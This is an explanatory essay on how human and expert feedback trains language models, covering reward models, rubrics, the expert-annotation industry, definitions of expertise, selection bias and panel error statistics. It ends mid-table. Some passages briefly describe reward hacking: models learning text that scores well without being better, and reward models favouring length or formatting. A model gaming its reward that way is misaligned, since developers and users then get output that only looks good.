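# Bias and Representativeness in Expert Feedback for Training Language Models

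## How human feedback trains a language model

Human feedback is a person's judgement of a model's output, which the developer uses to train or test the model. It can be a written example, a comparison of two answers, a score or a correction. Language models first become fluent by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a fluent model may still invent facts or ignore what the user wanted. Developers collect feedback to narrow that gap.

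An annotator is anyone who gives feedback, whatever their qualifications. A crowdworker is an annotator whom a developer recruits through an online work platform without requiring knowledge of the subject. A domain expert is an annotator whom the developer chooses for their presumed special knowledge of the subject, though deciding what counts as such knowledge is harder than it looks. A lay rater has no special knowledge of the subject and often stands in for an ordinary user. These terms are relative to the task, so a surgeon is a domain expert on hernias but a lay rater on tenancy law. The intended audience is the people the model's answers are meant for, and it may not include any of the annotators.

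### One medical question in training

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of about 20,000 medical training questions. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kilograms has dangerously acidic blood, and the model must work out how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies the shortfall of base in his blood (40 milliequivalents per litre) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. But the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks.

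A doctor who works for a developer might write an ideal answer to this question. Developers call that a demonstration and train the language model to produce text like it. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors.

The doctor might instead compare two answers that the model has already produced. Suppose both work out the 780, but answer A explains why a full correction is unsafe and recommends 150, while answer B recommends giving the full 780. The doctor picks A. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which is much of the appeal of comparisons. He cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers may be wrong.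 Annotators can also rank more than two answers at once. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

No doctor could read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs the annotators would favour. It gives each answer a number, the reward. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns a pair of rewards into a predicted choice:

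P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are their rewards, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and P is about 1/1.22, or roughly 82%. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%.

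During training, the developer penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.20 when the doctor picks A. It would have been about 1.70 had she picked B, and training would have moved the two rewards closer together and eventually reversed their order. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this process with rankings on 33,000 prompts. The correct dose of bicarbonate affects the rewards only through the doctor's choice, so a wrong choice would change them just as much as a correct one.

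The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point, because a model can otherwise learn to produce text that scores well but is no better for readers. Their annotators preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

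### What a rubric is

A single preference between A and B does not record the doctor's reasons. A rubric sets them out as a written list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Developers can often do without a rubric in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code, but few such checks exist in medicine.

Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric with seven criteria for the bicarbonate question. The weights below are the fixed values they gave each type of criterion in one version of their training. The last column shows how answer B, which gives the full dose and no caution, would do on each criterion.

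| Criterion | Type | Weight | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula for the total requirement | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
| Recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Not met |
| Explain why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Show the steps to 780, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Use the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Met |
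| Read the base deficit as severe and a reason for caution | Optional | 0.3 | Not met |
| Avoid silence on the risks of fast overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met |

A language model grades the answer on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets divided by the total weight. Answer B scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. A lenient grader might also credit B for showing the steps to 780, although B never reaches the adjusted dose, and the reward would then rise to 0.45. An answer that recommends more than five times the reference dose can therefore get nearly half the total reward. It would still score lower than answer A, and the ordering matters most in this kind of training, because the algorithm compares several answers to the same question and favours the higher-scoring ones. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a time. They also tested a version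 in which the grader used the whole rubric to give a single score from 1 to 10, and this performed better overall than the weighted sum.

Graders sometimes award a criterion even though the answer lacks the information it requires, an error *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". The paper reports that correcting one such award can change whether training encourages or discourages an answer. How well a doctor's careful rubric guides training therefore depends on how accurately the grader applies it.

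Doctors do not always write the rubrics, either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced the one above from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same small model on different rubrics and scoring it on 1,000 other health prompts against criteria written by physicians. Training on rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without one. In this experiment, a good reference answer conveyed the expert's knowledge about as well as a rubric the expert wrote. But the result concerns one small model and one test, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites another benchmark, RubricBench, which showed a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models.

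### Who gave the feedback

For most of this method's short history, the annotators were crowdworkers rather than doctors. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 articles gathered up to February 2023. Fifty of these used human feedback to steer large language models, and almost all of the fifty relied on crowdworkers for training, testing or both. The crowdworkers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI.

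The other regular source was the researchers themselves. In at least 13 articles, the authors did part of the work, such as writing seed examples from which a model generated more training data, drafting principles for a model to follow, or judging the results. In one case, two authors supplied the feedback and two others ran the human evaluation. Kirk and colleagues add that authors have influence even when they judge nothing, because they write the guidelines that annotators follow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" rather than to any broader notion of human values.

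The review covers published research, and commercial practice is harder to see. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of that data and the methods used to collect it.

### The turn to professionals

Crowdworkers suited the early work. More than half of the prompts for InstructGPT called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and most literate adults can tell whether a short story about a bear at the beach is any good. Crowdworkers are less suited to the bicarbonate question, where Answer B uses a genuine formula and multiplies correctly. A conscientious crowdworker who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake, and may well prefer Answer B to an answer that arrives at 780 but then recommends less than a fifth of that. Annotators who cannot check the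 substance of an answer have little to judge except its presentation, and Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models built on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

As models improved, more of the answers worth checking were of this difficult kind. Experts now often begin by finding questions the model gets wrong. According to the Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, they write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model answer wrongly, and then correct the answer.

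Brokers recruit these professionals and sell their work to the developers. The press most often describes Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies it places people with. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* also names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to two unnamed people who know its finances. In Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimates at least $17 billion for the industry as a whole.

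Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that software engineers are most in demand, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. The range of occupations is much wider. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* mentions air traffic controllers, improv actors and musicians, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions astronomers and poets.

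Advertised pay is high. Dagens PS found Mercor offering doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites. CBS News saw a psychiatry listing at up to $350, while "generalists" who look for errors in search results got $50. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that a recruiter offered civil rights attorneys $400, which is near the top of the range. Most of these figures are advertised maximums, so they are weak evidence of what people earn. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* (Angelo, 2026) reported in January that Mercor's average pay was $86 an hour; CBS News gives $105 and Dagens PS $111.

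The number of experts at work is also hard to establish. Mercor told Angelo that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor claims over five million domain experts on its website, but they can hardly all be giving feedback. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI*, also an advertisement, claims "millions of experts" in more than 120 countries and alumni of every Ivy League university. Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell experts' time.

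Gold reports that Mercor's experts consult a team of others in their field, draw up a rubric, and then grade the model's responses against it. Working conditions vary, and one contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of the AI, in which case the developer has paid for expert feedback that a model wrote.

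Alice Chiao, the doctor in Gold's report, taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now trains models through Mercor. She draws on cases from her own practice to write questions, some in the jargon of an intake form and others as a parent might ask them, such as whether a child with a cough or a fever should see a doctor. She then steps in when she finds a response misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

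The likely reader of the bicarbonate answer is a clinician, so a doctor who judges it belongs to its intended audience. Chiao knows far better than most parents which fevers are dangerous, but whether an answer to the parent's question is alarmist depends partly on how a worried parent reads it at night and how much risk that parent is willing to bear. Ouyang and colleagues saw the same difficulty with their contractors, who had not written the prompts and could only guess what the users had meant. Foody met a similar problem when Mercor hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon to make a model funnier, and he concluded that the company needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place. Training carries whatever outlook the experts share into the model's answers. How often would a patient choose the same answer as a doctor choosing on their behalf, and whose choice should the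 model follow when they differ?

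## What makes someone an expert, and how experts are selected

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes asks a model how to plan her meals now that she works nights. She takes a sulfonylurea, a tablet that makes the body release insulin whether or not she has eaten. A physician knows that missing a meal on this drug can make her blood sugar dangerously low, and when it would be better to change the drug instead of her meals. A dietitian knows how much carbohydrate a bowl of rice contains and what could replace it. Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years knows what low blood sugar feels like at four in the morning, and which advice is impractical during a fifteen-minute break. A developer who wants expert feedback on the model's answers has to choose among these people or justify asking all of them.

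### Five grounds for calling someone an expert

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to check. A degree or licence shows that its holder once satisfied examiners in the field, but it shows less about what they have learned or forgotten since. It also often covers a much broader area than the question the expert is asked. For example, a physician may hold the same medical degree as a pathologist who has not spoken to a patient in years.

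Occupation is a different kind of evidence of expertise, because people learn things on the job that courses leave out. A diabetes nurse may have no research degree but has watched hundreds of patients try to change how they eat. But people can also do a job badly for a long time, particularly when they never find out how their cases ended.

Measured performance is a person's record of correct judgements on cases with known answers. It comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it can be used only when someone already has the answers.

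Peers recognise expertise through publications, invitations to review other people's work, and recommendations. They can assess the work itself, which is the main advantage of their recognition over a recruiter's impression. But they also decide what counts as good work, so someone who dissents from the field may go unrecognised even when she is right.

Lived experience is knowledge that comes from being in the situation the answer is about. A patient with diabetes has this knowledge but no certificate to prove it. The knowledge can also be narrow, since what she has learned from taking tablets may mislead someone who injects insulin.

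The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish kinds of expertise by what they let a person do. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, as the dietitian can when she takes a patient's history and draws up a plan. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it competently with the people who do, usually after long contact with them. A journalist who has covered diabetes for a decade may have this kind of expertise. Giving feedback on text is closer to talking about medicine than to practising it, so the journalist might grade many answers as well as the dietitian would, but she is more likely to misjudge a plan that reads well and fails in the clinic. The patient is harder to classify because she manages the disease every day but takes little part in professional discussion of it.

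Other definitions start from the people an expert serves. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes accounts on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople cognitively, where only successful help counts. By that standard, a specialist whom the night worker cannot understand is less of an expert than a plain-spoken dietitian. The definition suits a model that answers laypeople, but it makes expertise depend on the audience, so a developer would have to consult the audience to identify the experts.

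### Being an expert and being taken for one

Developers care about these grounds because they hope that people who satisfy them have good judgement, but people can satisfy them without having good judgement, and vice versa. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the starting point for much of the philosophical work on this problem, separates objective expertise from reputational expertise. An objective expert has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, because if nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, avoiding a few common mistakes doesn't make someone an expert. Finally, she must be able to use what she knows to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an objective expert, whether or not she is one.

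Goldman's definition works well for claims that are true or false, such as the claim that a missed meal on a sulfonylurea can cause low blood sugar. It is harder to apply to the judgement that one meal plan is more considerate than another. Goldman leaves out violinists, billiards players and textile designers, whose expertise is mainly a skill, though he grants that the boundary is not sharp. The expertise of the Harvard Lampoon writers whom Mercor hired to make a model funnier is also mainly a skill.

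A person without expertise who has to choose between people claiming it faces what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem. He traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists who judge one another have an easier task, and Goldman draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how they do it. In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions on the subject to assess a colleague. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists she has already assessed this way. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or does not trust the ones he has, so he can use neither method.

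The novice can still look for other evidence. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good her eyesight is. Similarly, an engineer who hires physicians can verify their licences and ask whether they have treated people with diabetes. Some philosophers doubt that this helps the novice much, because interpreting the evidence takes expertise too. An engineer may not know, for instance, whether a certificate in nutrition coaching represents three years of study or a single weekend.

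Real credentials are not enough to show expertise either. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. His claim is limited to uncertain judgements, so it is no reason to ask a crowdworker about a bicarbonate dose. But whether a night worker will keep to a meal plan is uncertain, and a physician's licence is weak evidence that she can predict it.

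### Measuring judgement without an answer key

The obvious way to select experts is to test candidates. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* notes that this is simple when a correct standard exists, because one can select whoever comes closest to it. But experts are needed because such standards are rare in their fields.

Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that does without a standard. They argue that an expert must treat different cases differently, which they call discrimination, and must treat similar cases alike, which they call consistency. Their index divides one by the lack of the other:

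index = discrimination / inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau originally left open how to measure discrimination and inconsistency, and variance is a natural choice for both. Suppose four judges score three answers to the night worker's question from 1 to 10, then score them again a month later. A judge's discrimination is the variance of her average scores for the three answers. Her inconsistency is the variance of her two scores for each answer, averaged over the three answers.

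| Judge | "Fast until morning" | "Eat a balanced diet" | Timed meals, with glucose at hand | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 6.25 | 0.33 | 18.75 |
| Distracted judge | 3, 8 | 5, 2 | 7, 6 | 2.33 | 5.83 | 0.40 |
| Judge who likes everything | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 7 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Fasting enthusiast | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 6.25 | 0.33 | 18.75 |

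The dietitian's average scores are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which have a variance of 6.25. Her paired scores have variances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0.33 on average. Dividing 6.25 by 0.33 gives her an index of about 19. The distracted judge changes her mind too much to score well. The judge who likes everything is more consistent than the dietitian but hardly distinguishes the answers, and the strength of the index is that it gives her little credit for consistency alone.

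The fasting enthusiast believes that people with diabetes should go without food for as long as possible. She gives the dangerous answer the same scores that the dietitian gave the good one, so her index is identical. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) accordingly calls the index a coherence criterion. This is consistent with Weiss and Shanteau's claim that discrimination and consistency are necessary for expertise. A low index is a good reason to doubt a judge, but she can have a high index and still be wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) makes the same point about annotation in general, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

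The index also depends on which cases the annotators judge. Almost anyone can separate a dangerous answer from an excellent one, so a set of very different answers will make every annotator look more expert. The developer must also pay for the same judgements twice, ideally far enough apart that the annotators have forgotten their first scores.

### What researchers mean by "expert"

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, examined how machine learning researchers use the word "expert". They searched a large computer science bibliography for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert", "expert knowledge" and "non-expert", and kept 112 papers that described developing a system. Of these, 98 referred to experts and 30 to non-experts.

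Fifty-one of the papers gave no explicit definition. Díaz and Smith tried to infer one from the design of each study, but could not for 29 papers. One paper for which they could infer a definition described the three graduate students and one undergraduate in its evaluation as "experts in biology".

Where Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was usually formal. They recorded a profession in 31 cases, education or certification in 30 and work experience in 20. These categories overlap. A board-certified dermatologist, for example, has both a profession and a certification. Three cases were based on official documents and one on an ability that nearly everyone has, such as picking up an object. None of the categories is lived experience, though Díaz and Smith mention one project, which they call relatively rare, in which community members recognised details in tweets that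 social work students had missed.

They also recorded the stages at which experts took part. The most common was data collection, with 44 cases, followed by evaluating finished systems, with 26, and building knowledge representations, such as structured lists of medical concepts, with 20. Experts helped with testing in 15 cases and with designing the algorithm in another 15, but they helped formulate the problem in only 4. Just 18 papers involved experts at more than one stage.

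Formulating the problem means deciding what a system should predict and how people should use it. In the night worker's case, someone has to decide whether the best answer is the one that lowers her average blood sugar most, the one that risks the fewest dangerous lows, or the one she will keep following. The physician, the dietitian and the patient would all have views on this, but if they only score answers against criteria the developer has already fixed, their knowledge of what matters never enters the training. Díaz and Smith also cite a 1986 remark by Collins and two colleagues that expertise includes things the expert "does not know he knows". An expert cannot write these into a rubric, though they may still affect which answer she prefers.

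Díaz and Smith searched only titles, and only for papers in English, so their review, which they call a snapshot, is better evidence of habits than of exact proportions. It also includes papers from as far back as the 1990s, long before anyone trained chatbots. But other audits have found similar gaps. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined research on classifiers trained on tweets and found that the papers varied widely in whether they reported who had labelled the data and with what qualifications. On some of the audit's questions, "no information" was among the most common answers.

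Reporting has improved since then. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that authors now frequently state how expert their annotators were. Authors often leave out how they trained the annotators, what they paid them, how well the annotators knew the language, and how much the annotators agreed with each other. The study used a language model to extract these details, and the model's agreement with a human-checked standard was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between two human readers was 0.59, which suggests that even careful readers often disagree about what a paper says about its annotators.

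### Selection rules in practice

ExpertQA (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a collection of professionals' questions with expert-checked answers, has an unusually clear rule for who counts as an expert. Participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, needed formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it. Roughly 500 people in 32 fields wrote 2,177 questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about, then judged models' answers to their own questions.

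Healthcare and medicine count as one field in ExpertQA, so an orthopaedic surgeon and a dietitian would both qualify as experts in it. This does little harm as long as the surgeon only judges answers to questions she wrote. If a developer copied the rule but assigned questions from a common pool, she might have to grade meal plans. Díaz and Smith borrow the term "epistemic trespassing" to describe people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another.

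The arrangement also determines which questions the dataset contains. One of the medical examples is a question about the stage of an oesophageal cancer that has invaded a particular layer of muscle. Few patients would phrase a question that way, and a professional who never works nights may not think to ask about eating on a night shift.

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues first asked 19 people from fields including writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular name for low-quality text that seems to come from a model. Only 11 of the 19 had come across the term before. The researchers then hired five professional copy-editors through the freelance platform Upwork at $35 to $45 an hour. All five annotated the same 10 news articles and 10 short answers, then met to discuss the guidelines. The researchers kept three of them for the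 main work, based on the quality of their annotations and their availability.

A paid trial gives evidence of how well candidates annotate that a CV cannot, but someone has to decide what good annotation is. Because slop is loosely defined, that decision is partly a matter of taste. The three copy-editors selected this way often marked the same passages as faulty, but they agreed little better than chance on whether a whole text was slop.

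Academic projects tend to select experts by peer recognition. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether models can reproduce published research, used 30 specialists who each met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and service as a reviewer or comparable standing. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used three of its authors as the experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Some agreement between teacher and student may reflect their shared training as well as the quality of the messages. The authors warn against treating expert judgements as ground truth, since the three experts sometimes disagreed for good reasons.

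*Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of models that write Russian, required annotators to have relevant education, professional practice and familiarity with language models. The last requirement makes annotators easier to train, but it also excludes screenwriters and lawyers who avoid language models, perhaps because they dislike the models' writing.

The table applies each rule, adapted to diabetes, to the night worker's question.

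| Study | Grounds | Who could judge the meal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | Credentials and occupation | Physician and dietitian, after three years' work |
| Shaib and colleagues | Occupation, then performance in a trial | Whichever professionals did well in the trial |
| *LMR-BENCH* | Credentials and recognition by peers | A physician or dietitian who publishes research |
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* | Recognition by peers, and authorship of the study | The researchers, if they work on diabetes |
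| *Eye of Judgement* | Credentials, occupation and familiarity with language models | Physician or dietitian, if she uses such models |

The patient does not qualify under any of these rules unless she also works in healthcare, yet several of them would accept an endocrinologist who has never cooked for someone with diabetes. Díaz and Smith suggest treating different groups as experts on different parts of the work. For the night worker's question, the physician could judge the risk of low blood sugar, the dietitian could judge the food, and the patient could judge whether the plan is possible on a short break. This uses all three better than asking each for an overall score, though the developer must still decide how much each part counts.

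How closely an annotator's speciality matches the question can also affect the feedback. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts with deep experts, whose knowledge matched the question more closely, on long answers to research questions. Both groups kept their own assessment in 15 to 17% of the cases where they disagreed with a model's. Near-experts deferred to the model significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to regard the difference as subjective. The automated judge's assessments were also closer to those of the near-experts. A developer who checked such a judge against a general practitioner might therefore be more satisfied with it than one who checked it against a diabetes specialist.

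### Selecting people who agree with the selector

Researchers who know a subject, or believe they do, can test candidates against their own answers, which is direct calibration in Kitcher's sense. Ouyang and colleagues did this to help choose contractors for InstructGPT, comparing candidates' judgements with their own on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic selected annotators for strong writing, hypothesizing that good writers would also judge helpfulness and harm well. They put agreement among annotators at 63% for Anthropic and 76% for OpenAI. The higher figure does not show that OpenAI's annotators judged better, because the two figures come from different tasks and people selected for agreement will tend to agree. Lodoen and Orchard also describe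 a project by Menick and colleagues that used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts, which resembles indirect calibration.

A simple calculation shows how such screening can affect a panel. Suppose candidates differ in how much caution they want in medical answers, and their views follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The intended audience's mean is also 0. The researcher who screens the candidates wants more caution than most people, and her own view is at +1. She keeps the candidates whose views are within 0.5 of hers, or between 0.5 and 1.5.

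About 93.3% of candidates lie below 1.5 and 69.1% lie below 0.5, so about 24% pass. To find their mean, take the height of the normal curve at 0.5, which is 0.352, subtract its height at 1.5, which is 0.130, and divide by the share who pass:

mean of those who pass = (0.352 − 0.130) / 0.242 ≈ 0.92

The panel has an average slightly below the researcher's own +1, because more candidates are near 0.5 than near 1.5. Its variance is only about 0.08, a thirteenth of the original pool's. The panel therefore looks far more reliable than the pool, but its average is nearly a full standard deviation from the audience's.

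If the researcher had stood at 0 and used the same tolerance, about 38% of candidates would have passed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.08 again. Nobody could tell from the panel's agreement alone which researcher had chosen it. A looser rule helps a little. If the researcher at +1 keeps everyone within 1 of her, 48% pass and their variance is 0.25, but their mean is still 0.72.

Whether the shift is a fault depends on the target. If +1 were the medically correct level of caution, the same screening would have brought the panel closer to the truth. Screening for agreement with the selector works well when the selector knows the answer, as is the case for many screening questions, such as whether a text contains a threat. On matters of preference, screening for agreement mostly selects people who share the selector's taste.

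### Removing people who disagree with themselves

Some developers avoid relying on the selector's opinions by checking whether each annotator is self-consistent. In their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. They used two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people score models' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored two closely similar items at least 15 points apart.

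By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same routine greeting from a model at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators gave higher harm ratings on average. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points higher, on average, than those above the median, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

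Some of the removed answers were probably noise, since it is hard to imagine a considered view that would justify all three scores for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given identical material very different scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 14 involved a preference that the person seemed to have formed on the spot. In one of these 14, the person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classed only one case as a genuine but unsettled view. This classification is a matter of judgement, and it may not apply to the reversed verdicts, which come from PluriHarms rather than PRISM.

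Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors would be too harsh as often as too lenient, whereas the inconsistent annotators tended to be lenient. This suggests, but does not prove, that the filter removed some real opinions. If a prompt deserves a 95, a distracted annotator can err by up to 95 points downwards but only 5 upwards, so carelessness about very harmful prompts would also look lenient. Inconsistency and leniency could also be linked because some harsh annotators only appear reliable. A person who rates every prompt 95 never contradicts herself, so a check on consistency alone would rank her among the best annotators. Weiss and Shanteau's index would flag her because she does not distinguish between more and less harmful prompts.

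The comparisons in PluriHarms raise a further doubt. They rest on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers themselves thought that one prompt was more harmful. They still classified an annotator as marginally inconsistent if she rated the worse prompt 16 to 30 points higher, and 65% of the ratings on these pairs fell into that category. Some of those annotators may have thought that the difference in harm was large.

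Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably did not remove one identifiable group. They acknowledge that it misses people who consistently apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if the developer wanted to know whether the answer was comforting. It is not yet known whether the filtering leads to a better reward model.

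A developer could test the filter by asking the removed annotators to rate the disputed prompts again. If their new ratings vary widely, the developer loses little by leaving them out. If the ratings are consistently lower than the panel's, the annotators hold a more permissive view of harm, and the filter has been removing that view from the training data.

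## How a small expert panel trades random error for systematic error

Screening for agreement gave the researcher at +1 a panel that looked reliable but was almost a full standard deviation from the audience. Hiring experts can have a similar but milder effect. If experts vary less than lay raters, a few of them will give a steady average, but it may be centered on the wrong value. Statisticians combine random and systematic error by squaring each and adding the squares.

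### The parts of a rating

Suppose a developer wants to know what score, from 1 to 10, people with type 2 diabetes who work nights would give a particular meal plan on average. That average is the target. The developer asks a dietitian instead, and her score has four parts:

rating = target + group bias + personal deviation + occasional noise

Suppose the target score is 6.0. Dietitians as a group would give the plan 6.8, perhaps because they admire its exact carbohydrate counts, so their bias is +0.8. This dietitian marks 0.5 lower than most of her colleagues, which is her personal deviation. She is also in a bad mood, which lowers her score by another 0.3. Her score is 6.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 6.0, which matches the target only because her errors cancel.

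Now let n dietitians rate the plan m times each. Write b for the group bias, σ_u² for the variance of personal deviations across the profession, and σ_e² for the variance of the noise from one occasion to the next. The deviations and the noise both have a mean of zero, because b already includes whatever dietitians have in common. The panel's average misses the target by

error = b + (mean of n personal deviations) + (mean of nm noise terms)

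Squaring this gives the square of each term plus the products of different terms. If the errors are independent, the products average out to zero. The sum of n independent deviations has n times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has a variance of σ_u²/n. The same reasoning gives σ_e²/(nm) for the noise, and the total is

expected squared error = b² + σ_u²/n + σ_e²/(nm)

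The last two terms are the panel's variance. They shrink as the panel grows, because one dietitian's harshness offsets another's leniency. The bias stays the same size because every score includes the same +0.8.

Asking the same people again reduces only the noise in each person's ratings. If σ_u² is 0.7 and σ_e² is 0.3, the mean rating from five dietitians who each rate the plan once has a variance of 0.20. A second rating from each of them lowers it to 0.17. Adding five more dietitians instead would also bring the total to ten ratings, but would lower the variance to 0.10.

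### Five experts or eleven lay raters

Suppose the experts' bias is still 0.8 and their total variance, σ_u² + σ_e², is 1. The developer could instead ask lay raters picked at random from the audience. These raters have no bias, because the target is the audience's average rating, but they disagree much more, with a total variance of 9. Each expert or lay rater rates the plan once.

Five experts have an expected squared error of 0.64 + 1/5, or 0.84, compared with 9/5, or 1.8, for five lay raters. But eleven lay raters have an error of 9/11, or about 0.82, which is slightly lower than that of the five experts. Fourteen lay raters do as well as 350 experts, and fifteen have an error of 0.60, which no number of experts can match because the experts' error never falls below 0.64.

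Lay raters are often biased too. An online platform may supply people who are younger than the audience, have never had diabetes and sleep at night. The table shows how many lay raters are needed to beat a given number of experts when the lay raters are unbiased, and when their average is 0.5 or 1.0 from the target. The direction of the bias doesn't affect the error, because the formula squares the bias.

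| Experts | Their expected squared error | Lay raters needed, bias 0 | Lay raters needed, bias 0.5 | Lay raters needed, bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
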